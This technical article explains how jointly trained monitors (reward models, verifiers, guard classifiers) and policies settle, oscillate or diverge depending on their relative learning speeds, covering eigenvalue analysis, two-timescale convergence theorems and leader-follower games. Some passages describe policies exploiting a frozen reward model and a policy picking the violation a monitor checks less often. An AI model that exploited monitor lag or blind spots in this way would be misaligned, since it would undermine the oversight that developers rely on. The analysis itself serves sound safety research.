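# Stability of monitors and policies that learn on different timescales

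## How a monitor and a policy train each other

In machine learning, a policy is a model whose actions developers want to shape, such as a language model that answers questions or operates software. A monitor is a second learned model that scores or flags what the policy does. Developers need monitors because nobody can read every output, and because a training algorithm needs a number for each one. They often train the two models together, using the monitor's scores to train the policy and the policy's outputs to train the monitor. The pair may settle, oscillate or diverge, depending largely on which model learns faster. The symbol θ stands for the policy's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and φ for the monitor's.

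Monitors come in several kinds. A reward model scores an output by predicting how much people would like it. The discriminator in a generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to tell real samples, such as photographs, from those the generator produces. A guard classifier is a separate, usually small model that screens the inputs and outputs of a deployed language model. A verifier judges whether an answer, or each step towards it, is correct.

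### The loop

In each turn of the loop, the policy produces outputs and the monitor scores them. A training algorithm adjusts θ to make high-scoring outputs more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting far from an earlier version of the policy. People, or an automatic check that the developers trust, then label some of the outputs as good or bad, and a second training algorithm adjusts φ so that the scores agree better with the labels. The next turn starts with the updated policy and monitor.

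Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, write this as two objectives. The policy maximises J(θ, φ), the average score of its outputs minus the drift penalty. The monitor minimises L(θ, φ), its average error on outputs drawn from the current policy. J depends on φ because the monitor computes the score, and L depends on θ because θ determines which outputs the error is averaged over. If the policy stops producing some kind of output, the monitor's errors on that kind no longer count towards L.

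*RL Tango* (2025), which trains a language model on mathematics together with a verifier, reports that the policy's data can strongly distort a monitor. Early in training the policy got most problems wrong, so most of the verifier's training labels were "incorrect", and the verifier quickly began giving that verdict every time. Its step-by-step scores were then of little use to the policy. To correct this, *RL Tango* gave the rarer label more weight, in inverse proportion to the square root of its count. The verifier also trained alone for 40 steps before it began to guide the policy.

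The same cycle occurs across whole development programmes. Teams retrain reward models, strengthen automated judges and add adversarial examples, then optimise the policy again against the result. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) stresses that such repairs are part of the learning process, because each one changes the environment in which the policy learns.

### Three arrangements

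The tightest version of the loop updates both models within one training run, and *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) does so at every training step. The policy writes 16 answers to a mathematics problem, a reward model with access to the reference answer scores them, and the policy shifts towards the answers that beat the group's average. The same step trains the reward model on a pair of answers, one that a rule-based checker accepted and a corrupted version that a language model wrote and the checker rejected. The checker is unreliable overall, because it accepted only 63% of the correct answers on a benchmark. But 96% of the answers it accepted were correct, so *Cooper* relies mainly on its acceptances.

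A monitor and a policy can train in alternating rounds, with one held fixed while the other learns. Iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually works this way. Its monitor is a reward model that learns from people's choices between pairs of responses. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds. In each round, the current policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, a labeller picked the better response, a new reward model learned from the picks, and the policy then trained against that reward model for 6,000 steps. The labeller was a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters, whose judgement was treated as the truth. The reward models under study had 70 or 160 million parameters. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) also alternates, holding the policy fixed while it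 updates the reward model. The practice goes back at least to Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), early projects of this kind typically ran one round a week.

The loosest arrangement is a deployed monitor that its operators retrain on a schedule or whenever they find a gap. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a guard classifier at the company Sangfor Technologies that went through six such updates. Each took 16 to 24 hours, compared with a few days to a couple of weeks for the earlier manual cycle of discovery, labelling and retraining. The policy's parameters need not change between updates, but the traffic changes as users bring new requests and developers release new policies.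 The monitor and policy train each other only if developers also use the monitor's verdicts to train a later policy.

Operators may also hold back an update. In the procedure described in *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), a new version of the monitor goes live only if, on held-out traffic, it catches nearly as many violations as the monitor did before the traffic changed and blocks almost no additional harmless content. Updates can also make a monitor less strict. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* announced a change that should cause far fewer everyday health questions to trigger a fallback to another model.

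### Relative speed

A learning rate is the factor that turns a computed slope into a step. If α is the policy's learning rate, one update of each model reads

θ ← θ + α · ∂J/∂θ

φ ← φ − τα · ∂L/∂φ

The speed ratio τ is the monitor's learning rate divided by the policy's. When τ is above 1, the monitor learns faster. If one model is so much faster that it nearly settles before the other has changed much, the pair has timescale separation.

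Developers can also change the relative speed through the number of updates per round. *RL Tango* uses a learning rate of one millionth for both models, so τ is 1, but it updates the verifier once for every three policy steps. As long as steps are small, three steps change a model about three times as much as one, so the pair behaves roughly as if τ were 1/3. For a deployed monitor, the natural setting to adjust is retraining frequency. An operator who switches from retraining every two weeks to retraining daily makes the monitor fourteen times faster without changing its learning rate. Daily retraining is fast only if the policy's behaviour changes slowly by comparison.

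These settings can have opposite effects, and a single ratio may then describe the loop badly. Wolf and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001 for the reward model and 0.000001 for the policy, which gives τ = 10. But they fitted the reward model before each round and kept it fixed during the policy's 6,000 steps, so it was out of date by the end of the round.

In a small simulation by Gauthier and colleagues, the policy is a point in ten-dimensional space, and the ratio of the monitor's learning rate to the policy's changes during the run. The policy's rate falls from 0.05 to 0.001 while the monitor's stays at 0.001, so the nominal τ rises from 0.02 to 1. The policy also takes 15 steps per round. Each round replaces five of the 50 recent samples the monitor trains on, so an old policy's samples take ten rounds to leave the data completely, a delay that the learning rates don't reflect.

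### Rest points and equilibria

A rest point is a pair of values (θ, φ) at which both updates are zero on average, so that neither model moves. Game theory supplies the vocabulary for asking whether the learners have any reason to stay there. A best response is the choice that is optimal for one learner given what the other is doing now. For the monitor, it is the φ that minimises L on the current policy's outputs. At a Nash equilibrium each learner's choice is a best response to the other's, and neither gains by changing alone. (If one side commits first and the other responds, the matching notion is a Stackelberg equilibrium.)

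For learners that follow slopes, a Nash equilibrium in the interior of the parameter space is always a rest point. But some rest points are not Nash equilibria, because the slope is also zero at the bottom of a valley, where a learner that maximizes its payoff would gain by moving in either direction.

In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss. The original GAN is an example, since the discriminator succeeds to the extent that the generator fails. In a general-sum game, one side can gain without the other losing. The verifier in *RL Tango* earns its reward for correct verdicts and the policy earns most of its reward for correct answers, so both can do well at once. Most reward models also have a general-sum relationship with the policy, because they are trained to be accurate and an accurate reward model doesn't harm a good policy.

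### Reading eigenvalues

Whether the pair returns to a rest point after a small disturbance is a question about two rates of change, and a toy system with one number for each learner is enough to see how the answer works. Let θ be the policy's use of some forbidden shortcut and φ the monitor's penalty for it, both measured as deviations from their values at the rest point:

dθ/dt = θ − 2φ

dφ/dt = τ(2θ − φ)

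The first term makes the shortcut self-reinforcing, which can happen when training strengthens whatever the policy already does. The penalty (−2φ) pushes the shortcut down. More violations in the data push the penalty up (2θ), and the −φ term pulls the monitor back towards its best response, with a strength that depends on the curvature of its loss.

The Jacobian is the table of these four coefficients, with rows (1, −2) and (2τ, −τ). Its eigenvalues λ are the numbers for which the system has solutions that change over time as e^(λt). For two variables they follow from the sum of the diagonal entries, S = 1 − τ, and the determinant, D = (1)(−τ) − (−2)(2τ) = 3τ:

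λ = ½ (S ± √(S² − 4D))

Deviations decay if the real part is negative and grow if it is positive. An imaginary part means that the two quantities rotate around the rest point, with one lagging the other. The rest point is stable exactly when S is negative and D is positive. *Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games* (Chasnov, Calderone and colleagues, 2020) gives this test for two-variable games. In the toy system, changing τ alone produces all four possible outcomes.

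| Speed ratio τ | Eigenvalues | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −5 and −9 | Smooth convergence |
| 2 | −0.5 ± 2.40i | Damped oscillation |
| 1 | ±1.73i | Persistent cycles |
| 0.5 | 0.25 ± 1.20i | Divergence |

The rest point in this example is stable only because the monitor reacts quickly. It is not a Nash equilibrium, since the policy would gain by moving away if the penalty were held fixed. If the self-reinforcing term changes sign, from θ to −θ, the rest point becomes a Nash equilibrium. Then S = −1 − τ and D = 5τ, so it is stable at every speed ratio. Chasnov and colleagues prove three results for games in which each player has one parameter. Learning rates never affect whether a rest point is Nash, a Nash equilibrium that is stable at one τ is stable at all of them, and any stable rest point that is not Nash becomes unstable at some τ. The guarantee for Nash equilibria no longer holds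 when each player has many parameters, as every real monitor and policy does.

Real training updates in finite steps, so each step multiplies a deviation by 1 + αλ instead of following a smooth curve. With α = 0.1, the cycles at τ = 1 grow by about 1.5% per step instead of staying the same size. With α = 0.25, the eigenvalue −9 gives a factor of −1.25, so the monitor that converged smoothly under continuous updates now overshoots further each time. Eigenvalues also describe behaviour only near a rest point, and scores and violation rates cannot grow forever. A growing spiral often ends in a limit cycle, a closed path that nearby trajectories approach, and the loop then keeps oscillating.

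### The four outcomes in a log

Suppose the developers record, at regular intervals, the monitor's average risk score and the true violation rate, as measured by people or a trusted check on a random sample of outputs.

Under smooth convergence, the violation rate and the risk score both level off, overshooting at most once. Under damped oscillation, the violation rate falls below its final level, rises above it and falls again, while the risk score follows with a lag. Each swing is smaller than the last by a constant factor. In the toy system at τ = 2, the swings shrink to about 27% of their previous size with each full cycle.

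Persistent cycles have swings of constant height. At τ = 1 the penalty trails the violations by a sixth of a cycle, so it peaks when violations are already falling and is still low when they rise again. The long-run averages of both can look acceptable. In a short log, noise may make a stable loop look like a persistent cycle, because random disturbances keep restarting a damped oscillation. If the swings vary in height, noise is the more likely cause.

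When the pair diverges, the swings usually widen until one of the lines hits a limit. If the growing eigenvalue is real, the pair instead drifts in one direction without swinging. The score may then improve while what it is meant to measure gets worse, and this is visible only in the second column of the log. Bai and colleagues found that crowdworkers' ratings of their models did not match the predictions of the preference model, which they used as the reward model.

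Hong and colleagues plot the monitor's average score, where higher means more approval, alongside the policy's accuracy on a mathematics test. In a comparison run with a frozen reward model, which the policy learned to exploit, the score jumped to nearly 1.0 while accuracy dropped from 58% to below 52%. In the run that updated both models, the score stayed around 0.5 and accuracy rose to about 58%. Someone choosing between the runs by monitor score alone would have picked the less accurate policy.

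## How closely a fast monitor can follow a slow policy

The toy system converged smoothly at a speed ratio of 15 because its monitor stayed near its best response as the policy changed. The best response is the point where the monitor would settle if the policy were held fixed, and the monitor's distance from that point is its tracking error. Two-timescale stochastic approximation, the theory of coupled noisy updates with step sizes of different order, gives conditions under which this error shrinks to zero. Newer results also estimate the error partway through training, or when training never ends.

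### The coupled updates

Let k count the updates. The monitor and the policy then change by

φₖ₊₁ = φₖ + αₖ · [g(θₖ, φₖ) + noise]

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + βₖ · [f(θₖ, φₖ) + noise]

Here g is the average direction in which training moves the monitor (−∂L/∂φ), and f is the average direction for the policy (∂J/∂θ). The updates are noisy because each one estimates its direction from a limited batch of outputs and labels. Researchers in this field usually use α for the faster learner, so from here on α is the monitor's step size, β is the policy's, and the speed ratio is τ = α/β.

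The classical theory requires three things of the step sizes:

Σ αₖ = ∞ and Σ βₖ = ∞

Σ αₖ² < ∞ and Σ βₖ² < ∞

βₖ/αₖ → 0

Because the sums of the steps diverge, both learners can move far enough to reach their destinations from any starting point. The condition on the squares controls the noise. A step of size α turns noise of variance σ² into a disturbance of variance α²σ², and if these variances have a finite sum, the total disturbance still to come shrinks towards zero. The last condition makes the speed ratio τ grow without limit. With αₖ = k^(−2/3) and βₖ = 1/k, for example, τ is 10 after a thousand updates and 100 after a million.

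Using two speeds is a substitute for a nested loop, in which a developer would freeze the policy, train the monitor until it had nearly settled, take one policy step and repeat. Konda and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *Convergence Rate of Linear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, consider the nested approach sound, but it requires increasingly long waits between policy updates. With separate step sizes, both learners move at every update, and the effect is much the same. As *Multi Timescale Stochastic Approximation* (2021) describes it, the policy hardly moves on the monitor's timescale, and on the policy's timescale the monitor has practically settled.

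How much faster the monitor must be depends on f and g, which developers rarely know. Konda and Tsitsiklis give this as the reason for letting βₖ/αₖ go to zero, since αₖ/βₖ then eventually exceeds whatever value the problem requires. In some minimax games, however, a finite ratio is enough.

### Borkar's theorem

Vivek Borkar, a control theorist, proved the basic convergence result in 1997. In its usual form it has five premises besides the step-size conditions.

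- The functions f and g are Lipschitz, which means that a change in the parameters changes the update directions by at most a fixed multiple of its size.
- The noise averages zero given everything that has happened so far, and its variance grows no faster than the squared size of the parameters.
- The parameters θₖ and φₖ stay bounded.
- For every fixed θ, the equation dφ/dt = g(θ, φ) has a single settling point h(θ), which the monitor approaches from any starting point. The function h is itself Lipschitz, so a small change in the policy moves the settling point only a little.
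- The equation dθ/dt = f(θ, h(θ)), which describes a policy whose monitor has always settled, has a single settling point θ*, again from any start.

Under these premises the pair converges with probability 1 to (θ*, h(θ*)), and the tracking error φₖ − h(θₖ) goes to zero.

The toy system meets these conditions. With θ frozen, its monitor moves in proportion to 2θ − φ, so it settles at h(θ) = 2θ. Substituting 2θ for φ in the policy's equation, dθ/dt = θ − 2φ, gives dθ/dt = −3θ, which decays to zero. A growing speed ratio therefore guarantees convergence, even though the system cycles forever at equal speeds. At τ = 100 the eigenvalues are about −3.1 and −96. The policy then decays at a rate of about 3.1, close to the rate of 3 it would have with a fully settled monitor, and the monitor's error shrinks about thirty times faster.

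Borkar's proof compares the noisy updates with smooth curves, using a different clock for each learner. On the monitor's clock, update k lasts αₖ units of time. Over a fixed interval on that clock, the policy moves by an amount proportional to βₖ/αₖ, which tends to zero. The monitor's path therefore approaches a solution of dφ/dt = g(θ, φ) with θ constant. Every such solution converges to h(θ), so the tracking error tends to zero.

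On the policy's timescale, update k lasts βₖ. By now φₖ is close to h(θₖ), and because f is Lipschitz, replacing φₖ with h(θₖ) barely changes the policy's direction. The policy's path therefore approaches a solution of dθ/dt = f(θ, h(θ)) and converges to θ*. The argument requires θ and φ to stay bounded because the errors in these approximations grow with their size.

### Premises that a neural monitor may not meet

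Boundedness is hard to check in advance. The 1997 theorem assumed it, as did many later ones, according to *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (Mahadevan, Chen and colleagues, 2026). A neural monitor can easily violate it. Suppose a guard classifier perfectly separates the good outputs in its data from the bad ones. Under the usual logarithmic loss, doubling the weights of its last layer makes every correct classification more confident and lowers the loss. No finite φ minimizes the loss, so h(θ) does not exist. Penalizing large weights fixes this particular problem.

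Two papers from 2026 prove boundedness from other premises. Mahadevan and colleagues show that the fast learner's size at any update is at most a constant multiple of one plus the largest size the slow learner has reached so far. They then show that the slow learner stays bounded, which bounds the fast learner as well. *Convergence of Two Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (Vidyasagar, 2026) uses a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls along every solution of the smooth equations and so keeps the noisy updates from growing without bound.

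Neither result covers deep networks automatically. Mahadevan and colleagues require the update directions to grow at most in proportion to the parameters. In a deep network, the layers' weights multiply one another, so the update directions can grow much faster, and the Lipschitz premise fails for the same reason. Vidyasagar requires all solutions of the smooth equations to approach one point at an exponential rate, and acknowledges that his method works poorly when there are several equilibria.

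Neural networks nearly always have several settled values of φ. For example, swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, gives a different φ with identical scores. This is harmless, since one could restate the theorem in terms of the scores instead of the parameters. Having several values is more serious when two of them fit the current data equally well but give different scores to a kind of output that the policy never produces. A monitor may then have no tracking error and still score the first such output inaccurately.

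The settling point can also jump. If the monitor's loss has two local minima, φ may stay near one of them while the policy changes, until that minimum disappears and φ moves a long way to the other. The tracking error is large during this move, and a higher speed ratio can shorten the move but not prevent it.

The premise about the slow equation concerns the policy as much as the monitor. Even if the monitor is always settled, a policy following f(θ, h(θ)) may cycle or have several points it could converge to. For neural networks, the theorem is probably most useful locally. Near a rest point where the monitor's loss curves upwards and the reduced policy equation is stable, the same reasoning applies as long as both the monitor and the policy stay nearby.

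### Actor-critic learning, in both directions

The standard application is actor-critic learning, a family of reinforcement-learning algorithms that Borkar and Vijay Konda cast in two-timescale form in 1997. The actor is the policy. The critic is a learned estimate V(s) of the total cost that the policy will incur from state s onwards, with a discount factor γ below 1 for later costs. A critic is a monitor in the broad sense, since it scores the situations that the policy gets into. After a step from state s to state s′ at cost c, the critic changes by

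V(s) ← V(s) + α · [c + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The bracket is the difference between the critic's prediction, V(s), and the step's cost plus the discounted value of the next state. The actor makes an action more likely when that sum is below V(s).

A fast critic keeps V close to the true costs of the current policy, and the slow actor uses V to improve the policy. This imitates policy iteration, a classical method that alternates between evaluating a policy completely and improving it. The theory depends on this separation of speeds. Vidyasagar cites actor-critic methods as a case where the smooth equations are unstable at equal speeds and become stable once the critic is fast enough. The first rigorous analyses covered methods that store a separate number for every state. Konda and Tsitsiklis, in *Actor-Critic Algorithms*, extended the approach to critics that compute V as a weighted sum of features.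 For a fixed policy, the average update of such a critic is linear, which makes it easier to prove that the critic settles at a single point.

*Actor-Critic or Critic-Actor?* (Bhatnagar, Borkar and Guin, 2022) shows that the algorithm still works when the speeds are reversed and the actor learns faster than the critic, even though the policy then optimises against outdated scores. If V is nearly constant while the actor learns, the actor settles on whichever action has the lowest expected c + γV(s′). The slow critic then moves V(s) towards that minimum. This imitates value iteration, a classical method that improves the value estimate directly without first evaluating any particular policy.

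Bhatnagar and colleagues prove that the reversed algorithm converges when the size of the actor's parameters is capped. For any tolerance ε, a large enough cap ensures that the final policy's cost from every state is at most ε above the best policy's. They also compare the two algorithms on simulated problems with between 400 and 10,000 states and find them about equal in accuracy and computing effort. They regard their comparisons with neural networks as less conclusive, because several equilibria may exist and other factors affect the outcome.

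Reversal works here because both versions of the nested problem are well behaved: a critic settles when the policy stands still, and a policy settles when the critic does. Other pairs lack this symmetry. If the toy system's penalty φ stands still, the policy runs away, so there is nothing for a slow monitor to follow. In the variant where the self-reinforcing term has the opposite sign, the policy settles at θ = −2φ. Substituting this into the monitor's equation gives a rate proportional to −5φ, which is stable, so that system can run in either direction. A developer who wants a slow monitor should therefore ask what the policy would do against a monitor that never changed. (The two orders also differ in which learner effectively leads the other.)

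### A monitor that never stops learning

Shrinking steps work well for a training run that ends but poorly for a deployed monitor. After a million updates, a step of k^(−2/3) is 10,000 times smaller than at the start, so the monitor could hardly respond to a new kind of request. Constant steps avoid this, and they make the effect of the pair's starting point decay exponentially. However, noise persists, so the monitor keeps fluctuating around a moving settling point instead of converging.

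Lamouri, Baudry and Gast (2026), in *The Bias of Nonlinear Two-Time-scale Stochastic Approximation under Constant Step-Sizes*, calculate how far away it hovers. They assume that the parameters stay in a bounded region and that the monitor's pull towards h(θ) grows at least in proportion to its distance from it. The proportionality constant μ measures the curvature of the monitor's loss. For the policy, they assume a similar pull towards θ* once the monitor has settled. After the effect of the starting point has faded, the mean squared tracking error is at most of order

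α + β²/α²

The first term comes from noise. Each update adds a random disturbance proportional to α, which contributes about α² to the squared error. The update also removes a fraction of the existing squared error, roughly αμ. These balance when the squared error is about α²/(αμ), or α/μ. Smaller steps reduce this error because they average the noise over more data.

The second term comes from lag. Each update moves the policy by about β, which shifts the monitor's settling point, while the monitor closes a fraction αμ of the gap. The gap stops growing when these two movements are equal, which happens at a distance proportional to β/α. The squared distance is therefore proportional to β²/α², or 1/τ². A flat loss makes the lag worse because the monitor returns to its settling point more slowly and the settling point can move further for the same change in the policy. In the worst case, halving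 μ makes the gap four times as large.

The following figures set both constants to 1 and the policy's step β to 0.01.

| Monitor's step α | Speed ratio τ | Noise term | Lag term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.010 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 0.03 | 3 | 0.030 | 0.111 | 0.141 |
| 0.058 | 5.8 | 0.058 | 0.030 | 0.088 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.110 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 0.300 | 0.001 | 0.301 |

A monitor can thus be too fast as well as too slow. At α = 0.3 it keeps up with the policy almost perfectly but follows the noise in each batch of labels so closely that its total error is more than twice that at α = 0.03. Setting the derivative of the total error to zero gives the best step, α = (2β²)^(1/3), or about 0.058 here. The best ratio τ depends on how fast the policy changes. If the policy slows down tenfold, to β = 0.001, the best α falls to about 0.013, the best τ rises from 5.8 to about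 12.6, and the minimum total error drops to about 0.019.

Cleaner data also allow a faster monitor. If a developer labels four times as many outputs per update, and the noise constant falls to a quarter, the best α rises to about 0.093 and the sum falls from 0.088 to about 0.035. These calculations minimise an upper bound with invented constants, so they illustrate the trade-off but do not give a learning rate to use in practice.

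The sum leaves out another drawback of speed. Konda and Tsitsiklis warn that large steps can make the fast learner oscillate widely or become unstable, as the toy monitor did when its step was too long for its eigenvalue. The bound of Lamouri and colleagues applies only when αμ is below 1, a condition that rules out this behavior. Konda and Tsitsiklis add that a large β/α can prolong the initial phase before the errors reach their long-run size.

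The noise term is unavoidable in general, because Lamouri and colleagues construct a system that satisfies all their assumptions and has errors of at least order α in both learners. It is less certain that the lag term is unavoidable. In their example for it, a fast learner follows a slow one that moves away at nearly constant speed, and the squared tracking error is almost exactly β²/α². But a slow learner that moves away forever violates their assumption that the policy heads for θ*, and they leave open whether the lag term would disappear if that assumption held throughout.

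The lag term might matter less once the policy has reached θ*, because the policy then only fluctuates around that point, leaving the monitor little to track. The term matters most while the policy is still training or when users keep changing what they ask for, which is the normal situation for a deployed monitor.

A noisy monitor also degrades the policy. In linear systems, where f and g are straight-line functions of the parameters, earlier work bounded the policy's squared error by order β + α². Lamouri and colleagues show that in nonlinear systems the squared error can be of order α, no matter how slowly the policy learns. With unit constants, α = 0.1 and β = 0.01, the bound for linear systems is 0.02, while the error in nonlinear systems can be 0.1.

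Averaging over many updates does not remove all of the error. The part that remains is the bias, which Lamouri and colleagues prove is also at most of order α + β²/α². It arises because a nonlinear system may respond unequally to errors in opposite directions. If a monitor that is too strict changes the policy more than one that is too lenient by the same amount, fluctuations that average to zero still push the policy one way. The bound on the bias is tighter than the one implied by the mean squared error, since a mean squared error of 0.088 would by itself allow a bias of up to 0.30, its square root.

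### When each batch depends on the last

The 1997 theorem assumes that the noise in each batch is unrelated to earlier batches, which is seldom true of a monitor's data. An agent acts in whatever state its previous action left behind, and a conversation continues from the last message. In the simulation by Gauthier and colleagues, most of the monitor's training samples carry over from one round to the next. Mathematicians model this dependence as a Markov chain, in which the next state depends on the past only through the current state. The dependence makes errors come in runs. During a long stretch of harmless traffic, successive updates push the monitor in the same direction, so the noise takes longer to cancel.

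Mahadevan and colleagues prove that the parameters stay bounded and converge under this kind of noise. Earlier proofs for coupled learners either required independent noise or forced the parameters back into a fixed region after every update. Their result removes both restrictions and allows the noise to be unbounded. They apply it to an algorithm that estimates the value of one policy from data generated by another, and give the first proof that this algorithm converges with probability 1 when it also keeps a decaying memory of past states.

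In a monitor–policy loop, the chain changes as the policy learns. This is parameter steering, in which the policy influences the monitor's next parameters through the outputs it generates. *Finite-Time Concentration and Convergence Rates for Projected Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (Singh, Borkar and Moulines, 2026) allows for this by letting the slow learner's current parameters set the chain's transition probabilities. It keeps the slow learner inside a bounded region and requires that, for each fixed policy, the fast learner's average update brings any two starting points closer together.

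Under these conditions, the tracking error can be bounded with high probability after a finite number of updates n. If the monitor's step size is proportional to n^(−2/3) and the policy's to 1/n, the error shrinks roughly as n^(−1/3), up to a logarithmic factor. Halving it would therefore take about eight times as many updates.

Singh and colleagues find a faster rate, close to n^(−1/2), when training pushes the policy to the edge of the permitted region and the monitor's settling point is the same everywhere along that edge. The policy can then still move a little without changing where the monitor settles. In their actor-critic algorithm, which meets these conditions, the critic's error shrinks at this rate, and the gap between the policy and the best permitted one shrinks roughly as 1/n.

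The monitor can thus track the policy closely despite steering, as long as the data change gradually with θ. All of these results assume some version of that condition or a chain that does not change at all. They don't cover a policy that abruptly switches strategy, so that a small change in θ produces very different outputs.

### Convergence in the limit and in finite time

A theorem about the limit doesn't bound how long convergence takes. Suppose the toy system runs with αₖ = 0.1 · k^(−2/3) and βₖ = 1/k. All the step-size conditions hold and the pair eventually converges. But the system diverges while the speed ratio is below 1, and the ratio, k^(1/3)/10, only reaches 1 at the thousandth update. A developer who stopped after 500 updates would find the pair further from its rest point than at the start. Finite-time results are more useful for planning because they bound the error after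 a given number of updates, but their constants usually depend on quantities, such as μ, that nobody has measured.

Several earlier analyses of nonlinear systems found a mean squared error of order k^(−2/3). This rate comes from the trade-off between noise and lag. With β = 1/k, the noise term α and the lag term β²/α² are equal when α = k^(−2/3), making both k^(−2/3). The n^(−1/3) rate of Singh and colleagues agrees with this, since it is for the distance itself, not its square.

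Vidyasagar improves on this for systems that approach their rest point exponentially. With unbiased measurements of bounded variance, the mean squared error shrinks faster than k^(−η) for every η below 1. Ignoring constants, the error after a million updates is close to one in a million instead of one in ten thousand. Vidyasagar also gives separate rates for the fast and slow learners, and covers measurements that are biased or grow noisier over time, within limits, which matters for monitors whose labels come from an imperfect automatic judge. But a permanent bias in the labels moves the settling point h(θ) itself, so the monitor converges to the wrong place.

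Sarkar and Aggarwal (2026), in *Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, explain when a noisy monitor slows the policy down. They let the policy's step shrink as 1/k and the monitor's as k^(−a), with a between ½ and 1. They then split the effect of the tracking error on the policy into a part proportional to the error and a curved remainder, whose size is at most a multiple of the error raised to the power 1 + ρ. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, measures smoothness. It is 1 if the policy's update responds smoothly to the monitor, and 0 if the response has a kink exactly where the monitor settles. The policy's mean squared error then shrinks as

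k^(−min(1, a(1+ρ)))

The proportional part does no lasting damage because positive and negative errors largely cancel over time. The remainder may not cancel, since a policy that responds to the size of the tracking error regardless of its sign is pushed the same way by every fluctuation. The typical tracking error is about k^(−a/2), so the push is about k^(−a(1+ρ)/2), and squaring it gives the second exponent in the formula.

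With a = 0.6 and all constants set to 1, the policy's squared error after a million updates is about one in a million if the response is smooth, and about 250 times larger if it has a kink. Sarkar and Aggarwal construct an example that attains the slower rate, so no analysis of the same updates can prove a faster one in general. This is consistent with the rate that Vidyasagar proves, because the exponent also approaches 1 as a does. The result gives a monitor's designers a reason to avoid hard thresholds and clipped scores near the values where the monitor usually operates.

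The slow rate comes from the update rule, and Sarkar and Aggarwal change the rule to avoid it. They add a third quantity, M, which is a running average of the curved remainder and updates at a speed between those of the monitor and the policy. Subtracting M from the policy's update removes the persistent push, and the policy's squared error then shrinks as 1/k at every level of smoothness.

They prove this only for a simplified model of the behaviour near a rest point, in which the algorithm can observe the remainder directly. In a real loop, the remainder depends on the distance to h(θ), which is usually unknown, so a developer would first have to estimate it. One option they suggest is to freeze the policy for a while and collect a batch of data, but this brings back some of the waiting that using two speeds was meant to avoid.

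## How relative speed decides who leads

The relative speed of the monitor and the policy affects both whether they settle and where. If the monitor nearly settles between policy updates, it adapts to each change in the policy before the next one. The policy then acts like a player who moves first. If the speeds are reversed, the monitor moves first, and the two orders can lead to different violation rates.

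### Leaders and followers

In a Stackelberg game, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, a leader commits to a choice and a follower then plays its best response. As before, the policy maximises J(θ, φ), the monitor minimises L(θ, φ), and h(θ) is the monitor's best response to the policy θ. Let b(φ) be the policy's best response to the monitor φ. A Stackelberg equilibrium led by the policy is a pair in which

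θ* maximises J(θ, h(θ)), and φ* = h(θ*)

and one led by the monitor is a pair in which

φ* minimises L(b(φ), φ), and θ* = b(φ*)

At a Nash equilibrium, by contrast,

θ* maximises J(θ, φ*), and φ* minimises L(θ*, φ)

The definitions differ in what a learner holds constant when it compares its options. At a Nash equilibrium, the policy compares them against one fixed monitor, φ*. A leading policy compares them against a monitor that changes with θ, so it may reject an option that scores well against the current monitor but would score poorly after the monitor responds.

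These formulas assume that each best response is unique. If the follower has several, the definition must specify which one it plays. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) assumes it plays the one that is worst for the leader. When best responses are unique, the leader does at least as well as it would at any Nash equilibrium, because it can commit to its choice from that equilibrium and the follower will respond with the matching one.

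### Why the slow learner leads

A fast monitor (τ far above 1) stays close to h(θ), so the policy's payoff between its own updates is roughly J(θ, h(θ)). A leading policy maximises this same quantity, so the policy leads. When the monitor is slow, the policy reaches b(φ) between monitor updates, so the monitor's loss is L(b(φ), φ) and the monitor leads.

*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a spam filter. If the filter stays in place for months, spammers do best to write emails that get past it. If the filter retrains every few hours and spammers change their emails only once a week, getting past today's filter helps them little. Their clicks over the week depend on how the filter retrains in response to the new emails, so they do best to write emails that shift the retrained filter in their favour.

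The slower learner can lead, but it does not always do so. If a slower policy computes its gradient as if the current monitor were fixed, it ignores how the monitor will react. In general-sum games, this can lead it to a different point from the Stackelberg equilibrium.

### The two-violation game

Suppose a policy commits either violation A or violation B on each task, and a monitor has time to check for only one of them. The monitor wins if it checks for the violation that occurred, and the policy wins otherwise, so the game is zero-sum.

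If both must make a definite choice, the second mover always wins. A policy that commits to A meets a monitor that checks for A, and all violations are caught. A monitor that commits to checking for A meets a policy that commits B, and catches nothing. Writing C for the share of violations caught, the two results are

monitor first: max over φ of min over θ of C = 0

policy first: min over θ of max over φ of C = 1

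The first quantity, the max-min, never exceeds the second, the min-max, because a player in a zero-sum game does at least as well by following, and so responding to a known choice, as by leading. Here the gap between the two quantities is as large as possible, and no pair of definite choices is a Nash equilibrium.

Now let the policy commit A with probability p, and let the monitor check for A with probability q. The share caught is

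C = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

If the monitor leads with q = ½, C is ½ for every p. If it leads with any other q, the policy chooses the violation the monitor checks less often, and C falls below ½. A policy that leads does best with p = ½ for the same reason. The monitor catches half the violations whichever side leads, and p = q = ½ is also the Nash equilibrium.

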